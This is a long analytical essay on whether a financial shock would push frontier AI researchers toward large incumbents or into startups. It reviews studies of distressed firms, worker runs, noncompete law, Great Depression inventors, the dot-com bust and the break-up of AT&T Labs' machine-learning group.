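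### Applying to a distressed firm

Large firms aren't always safe either. In the 2008 financial crisis, some of the biggest employers in finance were in financial distress, meaning they might be unable to pay their debts or fund their operations. *Boarding a Sinking Ship?* (Brown and Matsa, 2016) used data from a leading job search website to study how people responded to major financial firms' job postings during that crisis.

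The study measured distress by the price of credit default swaps, a kind of insurance against a borrower failing to pay. The price rises when investors think default has become more likely. Survey responses suggested that job seekers judged these firms' financial health accurately. As a firm's distress increased, it received fewer applications, and the applicants were of lower quality.

The effect was especially clear where unemployment benefits were weak and for jobs that required advanced training. The result on benefits suggests that people feared unemployment, which should matter less to a frontier researcher with large savings. But frontier researchers have advanced training, and the reaction was stronger for jobs that required it. The study is unusual in covering a shock that hit a whole industry at once, as a collapse in AI funding would. Its weakest point is the measure of applicant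 quality, which Baghai, Silva and colleagues (2021), in *Talent in Distressed Firms*, describe as indirect and often based on the applicant's postal code.

### The most able workers leave first

Baghai and colleagues had a far better measure of ability. Until 2009, nearly all Swedish men took military enlistment tests at about the age of 18. These included a written test of reasoning and an interview in which a psychologist graded traits such as persistence, initiative and emotional stability. The researchers added the two scores together and counted the top 5% at each firm as its most able workers. (In a firm too small to have a clear top 5%, they counted everyone who shared the best score.)

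The study then matched each of 2,448 firms that went bankrupt between 2003 and 2011 with a similar firm in the same industry that did not. In the last three years before bankruptcy, a worker's chance of leaving in a given year rose by 6.7 percentage points relative to workers at the matched firms. The rise was 4.2 points larger for the most able workers than for their colleagues.

The paper's headline figure, that the most able are about 65% more likely than the average worker to leave a firm as it approaches distress, comes from comparing 4.2 with 6.7. It describes how much more the most able respond to distress, not how much higher their total chance of leaving was. Across the whole sample, about 19% of workers left in a typical year. An earlier version of the paper, which the researchers summarised for VoxEU, put the figure at 50%.

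The failing firms kept hiring able workers at about the same rate as before, which was not enough to make up for the extra departures. This steady hiring suggests that they were not trying to get by with less talent, since a firm with that aim would have stopped hiring able people first.

### Did they resign, or did the firm dismiss them?

The records do not include workers' reasons for leaving, and a firm that is running out of money might dismiss its best people because they are expensive. Baghai and colleagues therefore controlled for wages and used two further tests.

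The first test was whether people became unemployed after leaving, which is more likely after a dismissal than a resignation. Workers at failing firms were more likely to leave and become unemployed, but the increase was no greater for the most able. The researchers acknowledge that this test could miss dismissals of able workers, who might find new jobs before claiming any benefits.

The second test used a Swedish law that requires firms with 11 or more employees to lay off the newest workers first. Suppose 20 people leave a firm of 100. If all of them were laid off, they should be the 20 newest workers, so anyone with longer service who left probably chose to go. About 28% of the people who left failing firms left out of this order, and the most able were roughly 3 percentage points more likely to do so than others. This difference is fairly small, but it is consistent with the first test.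 The law also seems to have constrained firms, because hiring and departures both increased at small firms when Sweden relaxed it for them in 2001.

### Debt or a failing business?

Talented people might leave a failing firm because its products have no future, whether or not it has debts. This matters for AI because a financial shock would produce more labs with good models but no money than labs whose models nobody wants.

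Baghai and colleagues used exchange rates to separate the two causes. When the Swedish krona rises against the dollar, a firm that sells to the United States earns less, while one that sells only to Norway is not directly affected. They measured each exporter's exposure to five currencies during its first two years in the data, then looked at what happened after unusually bad currency movements. These movements hurt sales at all the exposed firms, but firms with a lot of debt were less able to absorb the loss.

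After such a shock, the chance that a heavily indebted exporter would file for bankruptcy within about three years rose by 0.7 percentage points, a 50% increase on the average rate. It did not rise for exporters with little debt. The most able workers became more likely to leave the indebted firms, by 1.4 percentage points relative to their colleagues, but not the firms with little debt. A fall in sales led them to leave only when it threatened the firm's survival.

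The exchange rate moved first, so it is also unlikely that the firms got into trouble only because their best people had left. The comparison is imperfect because firms do not choose their debts at random, and those with little debt had more than twice as many employees. Still, it is good evidence that money trouble alone can drive able people out. For an AI lab, a long contract for computing power could have much the same effect as debt, because the lab has to keep paying when its income falls.

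### How departures can feed on themselves

Together, these findings point to a serious problem for a small lab. A lab with 20 researchers might normally lose four a year and hire four, but in distress lose six and hire two. These numbers are invented, but they are close to what the Swedish departures and the AngelList figures would imply if both applied to the same firm. After a year, the lab would have 16 researchers with more work, a weaker product and a worse chance of raising money. More researchers would then have reason to leave, and applicants would have more reason to look elsewhere.

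In *Worker Runs*, Hoffmann and Vladimirov (2025) built a mathematical model of how departures can spread within a firm. The title alludes to bank runs, in which people withdraw their money because they expect others to do the same. When a skilled worker who is hard to replace leaves, the firm's prospects get worse, which can lead others to leave. A run could therefore begin at a firm that would have survived if everyone had stayed.

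A firm can reduce the risk by changing how it pays people. In the model, it does best by combining fixed wages with pay that grows for those who stay when others leave, such as a shared bonus pool or shares that have not yet vested (become the employee's own). Paying identical workers differently can also help. If some get mostly fixed pay, they have less reason to worry about who else is leaving, and everyone else can count on them to stay.

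Whether unvested shares would help retain researchers after a colleague leaves depends on how much the departure lowers the shares' value. Suppose ten researchers each have a tenth of a pool worth $100 million. One leaves, and the other nine divide that person's portion. If the departure lowers the pool's value by 5%, each of the nine now has about $10.6 million instead of $10 million, and a better reason to stay. If it lowers the value by 20%, each has only about $8.9 million. They break even at a 10% loss or, in a pool shared equally by *n* people, a loss of 1/*n*. In practice, forfeited shares may go back to the company and benefit its investors as well, in which case even a smaller loss would leave the remaining researchers worse off.

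Shares therefore protect a lab against losing an average researcher but not against losing a star, whose departure could easily cost more than one part in *n*. Vladimirov, in *Financing Skilled Labor*, is more pessimistic about shares because they make workers depend on their colleagues staying, so one departure is more likely to lead to others. The alternative is to promise fixed payments later, backed by a bank credit line. A profitable incumbent could easily arrange this, but a lab would struggle to get a credit line after the trouble had started.

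### Do departures really spread?

The evidence is mixed. *How Substitutable Are Workers?* (Jäger and Heining, 2022) examines 34,000 unexpected deaths of workers in Germany. On average, colleagues of the person who died became more likely to stay at the firm, and their wages rose. This would make sense if replacing workers is expensive and the firm therefore tries harder to keep those it has. But when a highly skilled or specialised worker died, wages fell for people in other occupations at the firm, probably because their work had depended on that person.

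Unlike a resignation, a death gives colleagues no information about the firm, and most of these employers presumably had enough money to raise wages. When a researcher resigns from a distressed lab, colleagues may well suspect that the researcher knows something about the lab, and the lab may not be able to afford a counteroffer. I expect departures to spread much more there than they did in Germany, although nobody has measured this.

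How colleagues interpret a departure seems to affect whether they stay. A study by Sajjadiani and colleagues, reported by REMI Network, found that layoffs strongly and immediately increased resignations. Resignations also led to more resignations, but the effect was weaker and took longer, because high performers saw them as a sign of better opportunities elsewhere and started looking. Dismissals of individuals had little effect, and sometimes made high performers stay longer. In a general shortage of money there would be fewer good opportunities elsewhere, so resignations might spread less than usual. Layoffs would be more of a danger, and a lab that cut a quarter of its researchers could lose several more it wanted to keep.

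### From these workers to frontier researchers

In the downturn of spring 2020, consumer confidence fell by about a third in two or three months and soon began to recover. In the financial crisis, it fell by 40 to 77%, depending on the measure, and took 19 months to reach the bottom. Bernstein and colleagues argue that their results are therefore a lower limit on the effect of an ordinary recession, especially because the government did so much to protect workers in 2020. I am not so sure. People would probably stay cautious for longer in a longer recession, but more of them would also run out of alternatives, and then a startup with cash might look attractive.

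Early-stage startup funding dried up in 2020, while later-stage funding held up. Some of workers' caution about small startups may have been a sensible response to this difference. If investors also stopped funding large AI companies, a later funding round would no longer be much of a sign that an employer is safe.

Most of the AngelList results separate established firms from smaller ones at 50 employees, a size that OpenAI and Anthropic had both passed by February 2023. The study is therefore some evidence that researchers would avoid the smallest new labs in a downturn, but hardly any evidence on whether they would prefer Google to OpenAI, which matters more for the concentration of frontier researchers. Brown and Matsa's result is more useful here because it suggests that applicants look at an employer's actual finances and not only its size.

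None of the samples consists of elite researchers with several job offers. The average AngelList applicant had about four years of experience. The bankrupt Swedish firms had 33 employees on average, and more than 40% of them were in manufacturing, construction or mining. Even the most able person at a small construction firm did not have rival companies offering millions.

A researcher who can get another job within a week could leave a troubled lab early, but could also stay until the end, or join a risky lab, with little to lose. The Swedish results partly answer which is more likely, because the most able workers there also found new jobs more easily than others and still left early. As distress approached, people in the top half of their firm by test score were 42% more likely than their colleagues to leave, and those in the top 5% were about 65% more likely. I would therefore guess that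 frontier researchers leave distressed labs early too, especially as a lab that is short of money will probably buy less computing power for their experiments.

It is less clear where they would go. Baghai and colleagues studied who left, not whether their next employers were larger or safer, and some employees of distressed firms start their own companies. Most of the Swedish workers also left failing firms while other firms in the same industry were doing reasonably well, which would not be true in a shock to the whole AI industry.

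## When does a downturn push people into startups instead?

Some people who leave a struggling employer start their own company instead of looking for a safer job. A downturn could produce more of these founders or fewer, because it usually makes their existing jobs worse but also makes it harder to raise money.

### How a shortage of money can release an idea

An employee with a promising project normally has good reason to develop it at work, where there are funds, equipment and colleagues. But an employer that runs short of money drops projects, probably starting with those that will take longest to earn anything, and it cannot match what the employee might gain by owning a large part of a new company. If the project consists mainly of what the employee knows, such as how to keep a training run stable, the employee can take it to a startup, and creditors can't seize it as they could a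 factory.

Several older theories predict that when a firm runs short of money, an employee's idea will go undeveloped. A heavily indebted firm may turn down a profitable project because its lenders would take most of the profit. Some projects are worth little without the firm's own equipment or customers. Investors may distrust anything from a failing company, and the employee may be too worried about money to risk founding a startup.

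Babina (2019), in *Destructive Creation at Work*, tested these predictions with US Census records that follow employees of listed companies into new firms. An industry counted as in shock if its sales had fallen over two years and its share prices had dropped by more than 30%. Within each industry, the study compared companies that already had a lot of debt with companies that had little, since indebted companies must keep paying lenders while their income shrinks. It then measured how many of their employees were among the five best-paid people at a company less than three years old three years later, a group that includes founders and important early employees.

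On average, 15 in every 1,000 employees made that move. After a shock, the rate rose by 21% for each standard deviation of extra debt, which would take it to about 18 in 1,000. Before the shock, the indebted companies had not been losing more founders than the others, and after an unexpected boom their debt made no difference. Both checks suggest that the shortage of money caused the extra departures, rather than some lasting difference between indebted companies and the others. The extra departures peaked in the third year and had stopped by the fourth.

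### Who left, and what they built

The effect was larger in high-tech and service industries, where much of a company's value is in what its employees know. Babina found no effect in manufacturing or in shops and restaurants. The better-paid half of employees accounted for most of the effect, and the companies they founded grew faster than typical startups and were less likely to close.

The future founders in the better-paid half earned an average of $57,000 a year in 2014 dollars, far less than frontier researchers earn. These researchers give up much more pay when they leave, but they can also raise money more easily and find another job quickly if their startup fails.

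By Babina's rough calculation, financial distress left the constrained firms with 11.3 fewer jobs for every 100 they had, and the startups that came out of them created 3.8, or about 33% of the loss. The 3.8 includes every job at the new companies, whoever filled it, and much of the loss came from hiring that never happened, so this doesn't mean that a third of the people who lost jobs went to startups.

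The 21% figure also compares companies in the same industry and year, so it doesn't capture anything that affected founders across the whole industry, such as investors losing interest. Babina found that an industry shock on its own had no effect on how many people left to found companies. A downturn therefore changed which employers founders came from, without clearly producing more founders overall. The national totals fit this, as the United States had 482,000 new firms in 2000, at the height of the dot-com boom, and 471,000 in 2001.

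More surprisingly, distress did not significantly increase moves to other established firms. Baghai and colleagues found that Swedish workers left failing firms in much larger numbers, but those firms were within three years of bankruptcy. Most of the firms Babina studied were healthy businesses that had borrowed too much for a bad year, and they seem to have kept their staff and cut hiring instead.

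Babina also points to an old problem with selling ideas. To interest another employer in an idea, you have to explain it, and then the employer can use it without you. For example, Ford appropriated the intermittent windshield wiper that Robert Kearns invented.

Frontier researchers have less of this problem, because they are mostly selling their skills. Someone who has trained a large model can get a job at another lab without first revealing any secrets. In *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, Nolan (2026) reported figures from the data company Zeki on the researchers and advanced engineers who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026. Of these, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI, which leaves at most 40% for startups, universities and everywhere else. These figures come from a boom, but they are a reason to expect a smaller share of frontier researchers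 to become founders than Babina's results alone would suggest.

### Research that fits the company poorly

Companies also lose ideas when they have plenty of money. In *Entrepreneurial Spillovers from Corporate R&D*, Babina and Howell used similar Census records to study what happens when a company increases its research spending. Doubling the research budget predicted an 8.4% increase in employees leaving to join the founding teams of startups, from about 13 in 1,000 to 14. It had no measurable effect on moves to other established firms.

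The new companies tended to be in a different broad industry from the parent. Doubling the research budget made a startup 4.2% less likely to be in the parent's own industry and about 35% more likely to have venture capital, though from a base of only 2%. Research is unpredictable, and it sometimes produces good ideas for a business the company doesn't want to be in. One of the paper's examples is WeatherBill, an insurance company founded by former Google employees. A more recent case is EvolutionaryScale, which Meta's protein team founded after Meta disbanded the team.

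An exciting new technology could lead companies to spend more on research and employees to found startups, without either causing the other. Babina and Howell therefore looked separately at changes in research spending caused by tax credits, which make research cheaper whether or not there is a new technology to pursue. The estimated effect of research spending on startups was about five times as large as when they did not isolate these changes. They suggest that the last dollar of a research budget pays for the work furthest from the company's main business, which is also the work most likely to end up in a startup.

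A downturn may therefore have two opposite effects. Financial distress pushes out people whose projects the company would have liked to keep, but cuts to research budgets leave fewer unused ideas for employees to take to startups. Companies in the bottom tenth for changes in research spending did lose fewer employees to startups than other companies. The effect of research spending appeared within about two years, so employees could keep leaving to found startups on ideas from a boom for a year or two after the spending was cut.

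### Graduates who could not get the job they wanted

People who don't yet have a job give up less by founding a company. Hacamo and Kleiner (2020), in *Forced Entrepreneurs*, used the LinkedIn profiles of about 640,000 American graduates, many from very selective universities. They compared people of the same gender who took the same major at the same college but graduated a year apart. Students choose a college years in advance and can't foresee which of two consecutive years will have the better job market, so the two years' graduates should otherwise be alike.

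When unemployment in the state was 10 percentage points higher, the share of graduates who founded a company rose by 2.1 points, from a base of 2.2%. Few recessions raise unemployment that much, and a rise of five points, roughly what the United States had after 2007, would increase the share by about one point. Graduates of the most selective universities responded more strongly than others.

Companies whose founders graduated into a weak job market were more likely to survive, obtain a patent and receive venture capital than those whose founders graduated in good times. People without a job might call themselves founders on LinkedIn because it looks better than a gap, which would inflate the count of founders but would not explain why their companies did better.

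The explanation in Hacamo and Kleiner's *Forced Entrepreneurs* changed between versions. In the 2020 version, a survey of about 1,100 people indicated that founders from bad years disliked risk more than other founders did, so they were probably capable people who would normally have taken a steady job. The published version (2022) instead emphasizes that weak job markets hit potential high earners hardest, and that these people start better companies. Either explanation could apply to someone who finished an AI doctorate during a hiring freeze.

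Laid-off workers in general do less well. *Aiming Low* (d’Astous, Garané and Scholnick, 2025) used tax records from 2001 to 2021 to follow Canadians through mass layoffs. Losing a job made people more likely to start a business. Those who started unincorporated businesses did better than similar people who had started one by choice, but those who set up incorporated companies did worse. Incorporated companies usually need more money and management skill, which recently laid-off people may not have had time to acquire.

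An AI startup that wants venture capital will almost always be incorporated, so this seems like bad news for laid-off researchers. But d'Astous and colleagues note that Babina's founders and the elite graduates started with more resources than the average laid-off Canadian. They also found that laid-off founders of incorporated companies did better if more of their former coworkers had run businesses, and many frontier researchers have such coworkers. Founders' rank at their old employer made no difference, so a senior title at a famous lab may help less than investors suppose.

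Fear of losing a job can be enough to make people who have one start a business. When Sweden relaxed its layoff rule for small firms, letting them exempt two employees, many long-serving employees became less secure. According to the Stockholm School of Economics' *Risky business*, employees in the affected groups became 33% more likely to start a business over the next five years. Fear of unemployment made AngelList's users look for larger employers instead.

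### Noncompete agreements

Employers can try to prevent these departures with noncompete agreements, which bar someone who leaves from joining or founding a competitor, usually for a year or two. Courts in some American states are more willing to enforce these agreements than courts in others, and the effect Babina found came mainly from states where enforcement was weak. Where enforcement was stronger, indebted companies could discourage employees from leaving to compete with them.

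Babina and Howell found no such difference. The two results are compatible, because a noncompete covers only competitors. At the distressed companies Babina studied, departures to startups in the same sector rose by 41%, about twice the overall figure. The startups that came out of higher research spending were more often in another industry, where a noncompete would not apply. Researchers who leave a lab to train a rival model would be competing directly with their old employer, while those who leave to design drugs might not be.

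California, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have their headquarters, voids employee noncompetes "no matter how narrowly tailored" under *Business and Professions Code § 16600*. *Senate Bill No. 699* (2023) added that they are unenforceable regardless of where and when the employee signed, so a researcher who moves to California from another state should be free to work there. Babina had no data from California. Since the effect was strongest where noncompetes were weakest, the study may well understate how readily people leave a troubled Californian company to start another.

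Britain is different, which matters because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent ‘In Despair’ Reportedly About Google DeepMind’s Noncompete Rules* (2025) describes clauses that kept some staff, especially those working on the Gemini models, from joining rivals for months after they resigned. Some senior researchers reportedly had a full year of garden leave, during which the employer keeps paying them but bars them from working elsewhere. Google defended its noncompetes as standard.

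AI changes quickly, so a researcher's knowledge of unpublished methods could lose much of its value during a year of garden leave. But the delay has not stopped DeepMind's people from founding companies in London. David Silver, who led the work on the Go-playing program AlphaGo, left after nearly 13 years and started Ineffable Intelligence there, which raised $1.1 billion in its first funding round. The employer also has to pay everyone it puts on garden leave. Alphabet can easily afford this, but a lab running out of money might prefer to let people go at once.

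In October 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, promised legislation to stop noncompetes from hindering startups' hiring (James, 2026, *Non-compete clauses which ‘trap’ workers to be prevented under new law*). A month earlier, Inherent Labs, a startup founded by DeepMind alumni, had published an open letter signed by 20 founders calling for an end to noncompetes, long notice periods and garden leave, according to a Ukrainian news report (Сизов, 2026, *Велика Британія планує скасувати правила неконкуренції, що розлютили ШІ стартапи*).

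The letter was right to mention all three. Ward-Brennan (2026) argues in *Banning non-competes is a hollow victory* that employers will respond to a ban with more garden leave, and that lawyers have already prepared the alternatives. Burnham's government has also been slow to say what it will do. Law360's *Budget Offers Slim Clarity On UK's Employment Law Priorities* notes that the Budget later that month gave employers little new information about the restrictions.

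### Founders and job applicants

These studies are consistent with the evidence for a flight to safety because they concern different people. The founders in Babina's study were working for established companies when those companies got into trouble, whereas the AngelList users were choosing among employers. In the same downturn, a few people can leave a large company to found a startup while many others stop applying to startups.

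The two groups meet when the founders begin to hire. Startups in Babina's sample averaged 11 employees in their first year, most of whom had to be willing to work for a company with no track record. If good applicants stay away, there may be more startups, but each will remain small. Founders can avoid this by bringing colleagues along, as Meta's protein team did. Tom Hurd, Zeki's founder, told Nolan that people leaving DeepMind to start companies were also "bringing some of their friends with them".

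*Forced Entrepreneurs* shows another way the two tendencies can coexist. When unemployment was 10 percentage points higher, the graduates it studied were 10 percentage points less likely to start their careers at one of the thousand or so largest listed American companies. If the survey in the 2020 version is right, many who became founders at such times would have preferred a safe job.

### Conditions for dispersal

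Suppose a researcher expects to earn $4 million over the next few years by staying in a job. Founding a company would bring $40 million if it found investors and succeeded, and nothing otherwise. With an 8% chance of success, founding is worth $3.2 million on average, so the researcher stays. Then the employer runs short of money. It cancels the researcher's project and its shares fall, which reduces the value of the job to $2 million. Founding is now the better choice. But if the same shock also makes investors cautious and cuts the chance of success to 4%, founding is worth only $1.6 million, and the researcher stays.

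The figures are invented, and they leave out the researcher's dislike of risk and the chance of getting another job if the startup fails. But they show that trouble at the employer isn't enough, because the value of the job has to fall further than the value of founding a startup. A downturn therefore pushes researchers into startups only if founders can still raise money or start work without much of it.

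A downturn disperses researchers only if their employer is in trouble, but researchers also leave healthy employers to found companies. In August 2026, Jeff Dean, Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le left Google to start Discovery Loop, and nobody thought Google was short of cash. Plentiful capital can draw researchers out of a healthy company. In a general financial shock, that attraction would weaken just as struggling employers pushed more researchers out.

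Babina's evidence is weakest on capital. The industries in the study were in shock only about 3% of the time, often one at a time, so an engineer leaving an indebted company could usually look for money while the rest of the economy was working. Babina suggests that founders used their own savings, raised outside money or found a partner who had some, all of which are realistic for a company with 11 employees. However, Babina doubts that an employee would start another General Motors if General Motors ran short of cash, and contrasts carmaking with high-tech and service businesses, which need little capital.

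That contrast no longer holds for all of high tech. A company that trains frontier models now needs startup capital on a scale similar to a carmaker's, though one that builds applications on someone else's model can still start with relatively little, like the software companies in Babina's data.

| Condition | Developer of frontier models | Maker of AI applications |
|---|---|---|
| Trouble at the employer | Likely at an independent lab that relies on outside capital; less likely at an incumbent with other profits | Likely at young firms that are not yet profitable |
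| Capital for founders | Needs very large sums, from investors the same shock would make cautious | Can start on savings, a small investment or early customers' payments |
| Work that can start cheaply | No, because of the computing power needed for training | Yes, as long as access to other companies' models stays affordable |

A developer of frontier models therefore meets the first condition in many kinds of shock but fails the third, and it meets the second only while investors are still willing to invest very large sums. A new lab that raised its money before the shock would be an exception until the money ran out. An application developer can meet all three conditions even in a fairly bad year, although its costs would rise if the labs it buys from needed cash and raised their prices.

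Someone who has trained frontier models and can't raise a billion dollars could still start an application company, as Erik Meijer did after leaving Meta. If enough researchers did this, frontier researchers would be spread across many more employers, but only the few companies that could still pay to train frontier models would do so.

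## What did earlier crises do to where inventors worked?

In the 1920s, independent inventors received about 70% of American patents, by an estimate from the economic historian Tom Nicholas. They worked outside companies and either sold their inventions or looked for money to start a business, much as the founders of technology startups do now. Then their share fell quickly. Babina, Bernstein and Mezzanotti (2022), in *Financial Disruptions and the Organization of Innovation*, put it at 65% from 1910 to 1929 and 42% from 1930 to 1949. (This is Asaf Bernstein, not the Bernstein of *Flight to Safety*.)

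The Great Depression began between those two periods. It may have pushed inventors into companies, or only coincided with a change that was coming anyway. Inventions were becoming more complex and expensive, which favored companies with laboratories and large teams. Babina and colleagues accept that this mattered. But independent patenting fell at about the same time in nearly every field, and new technology is unlikely to have put lone inventors at a disadvantage in all of them at once.

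### Comparing counties by their banks

The researchers compared counties within the same state to separate the two explanations. A county counted as harder hit if at least one of its banks suspended business between 1930 and 1933, as happened in 71% of counties. Before the crisis, independent patenting had followed parallel trends in the two groups. Afterwards it fell 13% more in the harder-hit counties. The gap opened in the early 1930s and was still there in the 1990s.

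One suspended bank is a low threshold, and a large county with many banks was more likely to meet it. But the result was similar when the researchers instead used the share of deposits in suspended banks, and when they matched each unaffected county with comparable harder-hit ones. The 13% is a difference between counties, so it excludes any effect the Depression had on inventors everywhere. Nationally, independent patents fell from 227,000 in the 1920s to 133,000 in the 1930s, while company patents rose from 156,000 to 172,000.

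Some local changes were much larger than 13%. Chicago had the highest bank failure rate of any American city, and independent patents in its county fell by 47% in the 1930s, compared with 9% for company patents. In Cleveland's county, independent patents fell by 30% and company patents rose by 14%. San Mateo County in California escaped most of the banking trouble, perhaps because Bank of America was strong there. Its independent inventors filed 21% more patents in the 1930s than in the 1920s.

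### Who gained from the inventors' losses

Company patenting as a whole was no different in the harder-hit counties. But relative to similar companies elsewhere, companies with no earlier patents filed 3.4% fewer patents, while large established ones filed 6.4% more. "Large" means having at least three patents in the previous decade, so the group includes some fairly small businesses.

Babina and colleagues then matched patents to census records to find out which inventors had filed them.

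| Inventors in harder-hit counties | Independent patents, relative to other counties | Patents at large established companies, relative to other counties |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier patent | Down 13.4% | Up 5.9% |
| At least one earlier patent | Down 7.1% | Up 4.9% |
| Younger half | Down 15.8% | Up 7.4% |
| Older half | Down 6.8% | Up 5.2% |

Young and inexperienced inventors lost the most as independents, probably because they had neither savings nor a reputation to attract investors. They also gained the most inside large companies, which suggests that many of them took jobs there. This second pattern is much weaker, though, because the groups in the last column differ by only one or two percentage points, which is about the margin of error on each figure. Large companies may have gained almost equally from every group.

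Among 5,295 inventors who patented mainly on their own in the 1920s and were still patenting in the 1930s, those in the more distressed counties were only 2 to 2.5 percentage points more likely to have switched to patenting mainly for a company. Most of the shift therefore probably came from newcomers who joined a company at the start of their careers and would have worked independently in better times. Inventors already working on their own who lost their investors were more likely to patent less or stop than to join a company.

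### Lost finance or weak demand?

Bank suspensions can be used to measure inventors' troubles even though inventors rarely borrowed from banks, relying instead on their own savings and on rich people nearby. Babina and colleagues collected the prospectuses of about a hundred young technology companies that planned to sell shares in Illinois between 1919 and 1924. Two-thirds of the early investors they could trace lived in the same city as the company. These investors were often bank officers or customers, and a banker could introduce an inventor to someone with money. When a bank closed, inventors lost those introductions, and the investors had often lost much of their wealth.

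But inventors might have patented less because customers were also buying less during the Depression. To check, the researchers replaced bank suspensions with other measures of how badly each county had suffered. Counties where farmland had lost the most value showed the same 13% drop in independent patenting. Land was a large part of local investors' wealth. Among business owners, 42% had at least 50 acres, and only 10% received any income from shares or bonds. But counties with high unemployment or a steep fall in retail sales did not lose more independent patents than others.

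There was also a national or at least regional market for patents, so an inventor in Cleveland could sell to a buyer in New York but would have struggled to find an investor there. Weak local demand should therefore have done less harm than the loss of local investors. This is fairly good evidence for the finance explanation, although the unemployment figures come from 1937 and may be a poor guide to the worst years. The researchers warn that finance and demand were too closely linked in the 1930s to separate completely.

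The inventions that disappeared were mostly minor. The remaining independent patents from harder-hit counties received about 14% more citations on average from later patents, and the total number of citations hardly changed. Inventors with very good ideas could apparently still find funding.

### Why the gap lasted 70 years

Independent inventors in the harder-hit counties never caught up, even after banks reopened and investors recovered. From the 1930s to the 1990s, their patenting averaged nearly a fifth lower than it would have been without the gap, and patenting by large companies averaged nearly a fifth higher.

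Babina and colleagues suggest that independent invention depended on a local network that took years to build, through which investors knew which inventors to trust and inventors knew whom to ask for money. After the crisis broke up the network, young inventors joined companies. That left fewer independent inventors for investors to back, and so less reason to rebuild the network. Before the Depression, such networks may have kept independent invention going in places where companies already had the advantage.

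Independents lost most where companies' advantage was greatest, as we would expect if that explanation is right. In technologies used by industries that depend heavily on outside capital, the long-run drop was 21.6%, compared with 14.2% in other technologies. Companies could buy expensive equipment out of their profits, but independent inventors needed investors. Inventors who worked alone also lost about twice as much as independent teams (20.1% against 10.9%), probably because complex inventions increasingly needed several specialists.

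The researchers found little support for two other explanations, migration and wartime research contracts for big companies. Inventors did not leave the harder-hit counties in unusual numbers, and the long-run drop was larger in technologies of less interest to the government. Mezzanotti nevertheless said in Kellogg Insight's *What Happens to Innovation During an Economic Crisis?* (2022) that the trends were not a "recipe" for the next crisis.

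### How safe were the large companies?

Large companies could also run out of money. American banks could not open branches across state lines in the 1930s, so even famous companies kept cash in local banks and borrowed from them. The Detroit bank panics froze about $19 million of General Motors' money. Ford lent local banks about $12 million to keep them open and lost heavily.

Nanda and Nicholas (2014), in *Did Bank Distress Stifle Innovation During the Great Depression?*, followed 2,064 companies with research laboratories from 1920 to 1938. After 1929, patenting by privately owned companies fell by 27% relative to companies listed on a stock exchange. Private companies were generally smaller and may have suffered more from weak demand, so Nanda and Nicholas put more weight on a comparison among listed companies. Listed companies sold nationwide, so two in the same industry faced similar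 demand even if only one was near banks that had collapsed.

A one-standard-deviation increase in local bank distress reduced a listed company's patenting by 7%. The reduction was 19% in industries that needed a lot of outside capital, and there was no clear effect in other industries. Companies in distressed counties that needed a lot of outside capital also shifted to less original work, as measured by how later patents cited theirs. The decline in their research staff was less clear than the decline in their patenting, which suggests that many scientists kept their jobs but worked on safer projects.

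Corporate research held up well over the decade because only 13% of the 2,064 companies were both in a capital-intensive industry and in a county with above-median distress. Even the worst-hit companies were catching up by the late 1930s. The chemicals company DuPont spent more than $1 million between 1931 and 1934 on research to develop synthetic fibers, and by 1937, 40% of its sales came from products that had not existed before 1929. Employment in industrial research almost tripled between 1933 and 1940, so inventors who wanted a company job could increasingly find one.

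The two Depression studies assigned counties differently, which may help explain why their results appear to conflict. Babina and colleagues, who found that large companies patented more in distressed counties, assigned each patent to its inventor's county. Nanda and Nicholas assigned each company to the county of its headquarters. A company with healthy banks at home could hire an inventor in a county whose banks had failed, which would raise Babina and colleagues' patent count for that county but not Nanda and Nicholas's. Babina and colleagues' results also run through the 1940s, which gave the companies that had suffered most more time to recover.

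### The dot-com bust

The crash after the late-1990s internet boom hit technology hardest, unlike the Depression, which damaged almost every industry. *Crash and reboot* (Mann and Luo, 2010) describes how high-tech employment and wages in Silicon Valley fell sharply from 2000 to 2004 and then recovered gradually.

The Sphere Institute, a San Francisco Bay Area policy research firm, followed a million workers through the bust. Matloff (2004), in *finally, a truthful report out of Silicon Valley*, reproduces the Mercury News report on its findings. About half of the Californians who worked in technology in 2000 had left the field by 2003. Nearly a quarter had taken other kinds of jobs in the state. Another 28% no longer appeared in California's employment records, because they had moved away, become self-employed or lost their jobs. Some of them may still have been working in technology in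 another state, so the share who left the field is uncertain.

More skilled and better-paid workers were more likely to stay in technology, and their wages rose by 8 to 14% during the bust. Many of those who took jobs elsewhere accepted pay cuts of 10 to 30%. About a third of the Bay Area's technology workers were at companies less than ten years old, even though these companies were three times as likely to fail as older ones.

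### The machine-learning group at AT&T Labs

AT&T set up a new research laboratory, AT&T Labs, in the mid-1990s, when it split off Lucent, which kept most of Bell Labs. The new lab attracted leading computer scientists and mathematicians, including a group of about 15 working on AI and machine learning. Michael Kearns, who ran the group from 1997 to 2001, believed it was the strongest of its kind in the world, or close to it.

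AT&T got into trouble after spending heavily during the boom on cable television and wireless businesses that it later had to dispose of. Its research and development spending fell from $550 million in 1999 to $254 million in 2002, according to The Star-Ledger's *Talent leak drains AT&T think tank* (2004). In January 2002 it announced 5,000 layoffs across the company, according to the Las Vegas Sun's *Telecommunications giant cutting 5,000 jobs* (2002). That month AT&T Labs laid off about 200 scientists, nearly half of its core research staff.

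Others left by choice. Peter Shor, who had shown how a quantum computer might break strong encryption, felt isolated after so many colleagues had gone, and he left for MIT. The security researcher Avi Rubin decided to leave when a coworker was laid off, and went to Johns Hopkins University. The lab had also begun to restrict travel and publication, and the privacy expert Lorrie Cranor paid her own way to present a paper at a conference before moving to Carnegie Mellon. These departures resemble the worker runs that Hoffmann and Vladimirov modeled.

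The Star-Ledger reports where 15 former staff went. Eleven had gone to universities, though one of the 11 had left as early as 1999. Of the others, one started a research firm and the AI researcher Ron Brachman joined DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency. The article also mentions moves to Microsoft and Google. The true share who went to universities was probably lower, because a reporter would naturally write about well-known scientists, who could most easily become professors.

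Kearns, who had moved to the University of Pennsylvania, wrote to the newspaper's reporter in October 2005 about the decline of AI research in New Jersey, where Bell Labs and the Japanese company NEC had also had groups. He said the talent was by then "largely in academia and geographically dispersed". He pointed out that a university department that hires one AI researcher is much less likely to hire another the following year. A company could build a large team in a single field, but no university was likely to hire all 15 people.

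The work was also cheap enough for universities to take on. Kearns estimated that the whole group had cost a little over $2 million a year, including equipment and travel, or roughly $130,000 a person. Few of its members would have needed a computer that only a large company could afford, so they could move to a university and continue much the same research.

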